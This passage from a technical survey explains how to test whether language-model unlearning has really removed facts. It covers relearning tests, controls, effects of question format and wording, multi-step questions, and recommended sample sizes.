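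Nobody can change the year the organisation was founded and retrain the model. An experimenter could approximate this with an invented town by inserting a randomly chosen founding year, unlearning it, and repeating the process with other years. Even then, there are too many possible ways to read a year from billions of weights to try them all.

#### The procedure

Deeb and Roger therefore estimate what remains with a relearning test.

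1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess each other.
2. Divide them at random into a retraining part and a test part.
3. Unlearn all of them.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on the retraining part.
5. Ask it about the test part.

The data used for retraining contains no answers to the test questions. If the model gives those answers again after retraining, they were probably in the weights all along, and retraining only undid whatever stopped the model from using them.

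They ran this on Llama 3 8B with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Three sets of facts came from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a filtered selection from WMDP. The fourth set paired invented names with random birth years, which they inserted by fine-tuning. They used plain statements for unlearning but four-option questions for retraining and testing, so that a method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format.

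They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For the main results they chose settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on material to keep. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the test part.

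#### The results

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the event-year answers were still recoverable after much stronger unlearning with RMU, which reduced accuracy on retained material to 25%. The harmless event years gave the same result as the WMDP questions, so researchers can repeat the experiment using only the event years.

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was under 35% with gradient ascent and with wrong answers, but high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, which fits the faster loss of invented items in GEMMU. The RMU result shows that these changes are not easy to reverse with every method. Deeb and Roger had only one set of fine-tuned facts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

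#### The 31.2% control

A recovery rate under 35% is little or no better than a model without the knowledge can score on these four-option questions. To measure that baseline, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never been trained on the birthdays, retrained it on the 628 birthdays in the retraining part, and tested it on the other 157. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%.

Six points above guessing is a small margin. With 157 questions, luck alone often moves a score by three or four points, and taking the best result from many training settings raises it further. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a score of 31.2% corresponds to a recovery rate slightly above 31%. The two results under 35% are therefore close to what complete removal would give.

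The event years have no such control, so retraining on hundreds of dates could have made the model better at estimating other dates. Comparing it with the original model, retrained the same way, reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

#### Checks on the test itself

An early version of the birthday data contained a few duplicate names with different birth years, and retraining recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered the birthdays for two of the three methods. Experimenters should search their data for repeated names before training.

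Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects knowledge that is still in the model. They inserted birthdays by training only the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Accuracy on the birthdays to forget fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%, about the same as for birthdays the model was meant to keep.

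A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring some facts might not restore the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Later studies agree that retraining often brings back material a model appeared to have forgotten, but they disagree about why and about how much of the recovery is real.

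The most important objection to relearning tests, raised by Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, is that a model can improve on questions whose answers it never knew. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model could not have seen TOFU's fictitious authors before, but its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. It must have learned patterns that the questions share, as models did on FictionalQA. In a relearning test without a control, an experimenter would have counted this improvement as recovered knowledge.

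The objection does not overturn Deeb and Roger's birthday results, because they measured this effect with a control and found it was small. It is more serious for studies that retrain on TOFU questions and report only the unlearned model's score. Retraining a reference model on the same questions would fix the problem.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much information a test gives the model, report results in several question formats, and use tests of exact memorisation as a minimum standard. If a model can still reproduce a training sentence from a very short prompt, unlearning has failed, but the absence of such a prompt is only weak evidence that unlearning has worked.

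#### Shared wording or shared topic

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that includes retraining texts at three distances from the forgotten topic. In one harmless case, a model unlearned the Harry Potter novels by gradient ascent, and its answers then overlapped with the original model's by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining on a passage about the character Harry Potter raised the overlap to 0.49, general text about magic raised it to 0.35, and meaningless filler text left it at 0.29. They concluded that retraining on text closer to the forgotten topic brings back more of what the model had unlearned.

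*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found a flaw in this comparison. The three texts had different lengths, and each model trained on its text once, so some models received more updates than others. When the runs had equal numbers of updates and were compared by their best scores, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, even the filler text brought back about as much unlearned knowledge as the others.

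The same paper then compared topic and wording directly on TOFU. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test questions asked for the full name of the author born in a certain place on a certain date. One retraining set had other questions about the same ten authors. The second had questions in the same form as the test questions, but about authors the model was meant to remember. On a measure based on how many letters would have to change, the second set was about twice as similar to the test questions, at 0.45 compared with 0.23.

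With all three unlearning methods, the same-form questions restored more names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they often contained the missing names. Guessing can't explain the recovery, since an answer counted only if it gave the full name exactly.

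The names returned because unlearning had suppressed the wording before them faster than the names themselves. The answers all began with phrases such as "The full name of the author is", and retraining on the same form restored the phrase, which then led to the name. When the experimenters reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of what it should, with an overlap score on the retain set of 0.41 instead of 0.10, partly because varied wording needed fewer steps.

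Shared wording probably doesn't explain all of Deeb and Roger's results, since they unlearned statements and retrained on questions. But a relearning test should still use the same form for retraining and testing, because a test that retrains on related text in a different form may miss most of what remains.

### How the choice of test changes the result

#### Question format

Even a multiple-choice question can be scored in more than one way. If the options for Veskmoor's province are lettered A to D, an experimenter can check which letter the model gives the highest probability, or leave out the letters and compare the probabilities of the province names. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on WMDP questions after retraining unlearned models. The models mostly returned to their original accuracy when scored by letter, but often did not when scored by answer text, especially after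 NPO. An experimenter who scored only by letter would therefore report that unlearning had failed, but might have reported success using only the text.

Each test format can probably miss knowledge that another reveals. Krishnan and colleagues' models failed questions about invented people but could still complete those people's biographies, so a low score in one format doesn't show that a fact is gone.

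The choice of test material matters as much as the format. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the unlearned text with scores on text that had a related meaning but different wording. The scores differed noticeably in 61.1% of the combinations tested, usually because the related text appeared less forgotten. Such a difference is a failure only if the experimenter meant to remove the knowledge, and not just the influence of the unlearned text.

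#### Questions about two people at once

Real users mix questions about forgotten and retained facts, so Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. In one example, a reference model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse declined both, including the one it should have answered. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forgotten authors, answered both correctly and so leaked the forgotten fact.

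BLUR contains 400 such pairs for TOFU. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much of the original model's answer to the retained question remained in the reply.

| Method | Retained question alone | Together with a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| SCRUB | 0.48 | 0.28 |

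Gradient ascent looks robust only because it had already damaged the retained answers. On Harry Potter questions, scores fell to about half with most methods. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with unlearning, because any model might answer a question less fully when it is paired with another. Hu and colleagues do not give the original model's score on the pairs. Running the pairs on the original model and the reference model would show how much of the drop this effect explains.

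A related check puts a forgotten term among the wrong options of an unrelated question. For the invented towns, "Veskmoor" could be a wrong answer to a question about the capital of Portugal. In BLUR's version, the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61% to 50% on general exam questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB lost less than one point or gained slightly. RMU apparently left its model sensitive to the forgotten words wherever they appear.

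#### Questions with several steps

A model may fail a direct question about a forgotten fact but still use that fact to work out another answer. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) first asked a model what it knew about each target and turned its answers into a network of facts. They then wrote questions that followed one, two or three links in that network, such as who wrote the book whose main character has a certain name. The results below are averages for 12 unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

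| Steps in the question | Accuracy before unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 20.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 27.0% | 28% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 33.9% | 40% |

The targets were real celebrities, so new work should not copy the data. Also, no reference model could show how often a model would reach the right answer through other clues.

Shah and colleagues offer a possible reason for the pattern. Models usually computed the answer to a direct question in their middle layers. For two-step questions, they identified the book in the early layers and the author in later ones, so unlearning that disrupts the direct route may leave the two-step route working.

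Accuracy also fell on neighbouring facts in the network, from 98.9% to 61.7% on facts one link from the target and from 98.1% to 67.7% on facts two links away. When the prompt instructed the model to forget someone, accuracy was 93.4% on common relations, such as marriage, for people unrelated to the target, but only 34.2% on facts one link from the target. Testing only unrelated people would have made that method look almost harmless.

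An experimenter can ask the same questions about an invented country without these drawbacks. If the model should forget that the town of Veskmoor is in the province of Ostrivale, the experimenter can ask which province Plinstock's twin town is in, where the twin town is Veskmoor. A reference model should get this right about one time in ten if nothing else in the data reveals the province.

### A minimum set of tests

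Three kinds of target need somewhat different tests. The sample sizes below are large enough to detect serious failures but too small to rank two good methods.

| | Edited fact | Invented fact | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 edits | 100 facts to forget and 100 to keep, spread over at least 50 people or towns | 20 codes to forget and 20 to keep |
| Controls | The unedited model | Two reference models, and 100 questions about names absent from training | A reference model, and 20 codes that were never planted |
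| Direct test | Three new wordings for each edit | A question, an unfinished sentence and a four-option question for each fact | Exposure, and whether the model outputs the code |
| Indirect test | One consequence of each edit | A two-step question, and a pair with a retained fact | The same code in a new sentence |
| What should stay | Five neighbour facts for each edit | The 100 facts to keep | The 20 codes to keep |
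| Relearning test | Only if the edit should remove the old answer | Retrain on 80 forgotten facts and test the other 20 | Retrain on ten forgotten codes and test the other ten |

#### Sample sizes

A score of zero means little if the test is small. If a model gets none of 20 questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. That limit falls to 3% with 100 questions and 1% with 300. For facts the model should keep, a score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, so a loss of two or three points would go unnoticed.

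The relearning test should hold out each fact once. For 100 invented founding years, this takes five runs, each of which retrains a fresh copy of the unlearned model on 80 of the years and tests it on a different 20. A model that guesses at random among 500 years would get two or more of the 100 right less than 2% of the time, so even a few correct answers are good evidence of a leak.

Codes need fewer items because exposure is a graded score. With 20 forgotten codes and 20 that were never planted, the difference between their average exposures has a margin of error of about 0.9 bits if unlearning has succeeded. The two halves of the forgotten codes should switch roles in a second relearning run.

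The experimenter should repeat every relearning run on the reference model with the same settings. If they try six learning rates on the unlearned model and report the best result, they should try all six on the reference model as well.

For edits, a relearning test is worthwhile only when someone claims that the old answer is gone. The experimenter trains the model on the old answers for 80 of 100 edits and checks whether the other 20 return too.

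#### Recognising a false success

| False success | Why the target seems to have gone | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The reply contains no answer | The model still picks the right option from four, or declines both halves of a pair |
| Broken output | The model says nothing sensible | Answers to unrelated questions have become repetitive or meaningless |
| Lost neighbours | The model has forgotten a whole region of knowledge | Facts to keep fall along with the target, while distant facts survive |
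| Format-only forgetting | The test repeats the wording used for unlearning | The answer returns in an unfinished sentence, a two-step question or a relearning test |

A model can refuse to answer questions about a forgotten town while still storing the facts. The 100 questions about names absent from training help to detect this, because a model that has lost the facts should respond to a forgotten town as it would to one that never existed. If it declines 95% of questions about forgotten towns but makes up answers about unknown ones, it has only learned to refuse.

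Edits can fail in the same ways. A model that answers "Rome" to every prompt passes an automatic search for the new answer, so an experimenter should read at least 50 replies in full. If the model answers "Rome" only when the prompt uses the wording from the edit, the change is format-only.

If the model refuses to give a secret code, the code's exposure stays high even though the code never appears. If the exposure of the codes it was meant to keep has also dropped to the level of codes that were never planted, the method has damaged the model's memory for codes in general. When the model works as an agent, the search for each code must cover all the channels in K-Bench, not only the final answer.

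The experimenter should write all the questions and set the pass marks before unlearning starts, and hold back a third of the questions until the method's settings are final. Otherwise, repeated adjustment can produce a method that passes only the questions its developers have seen, as the name search did on TOFU.
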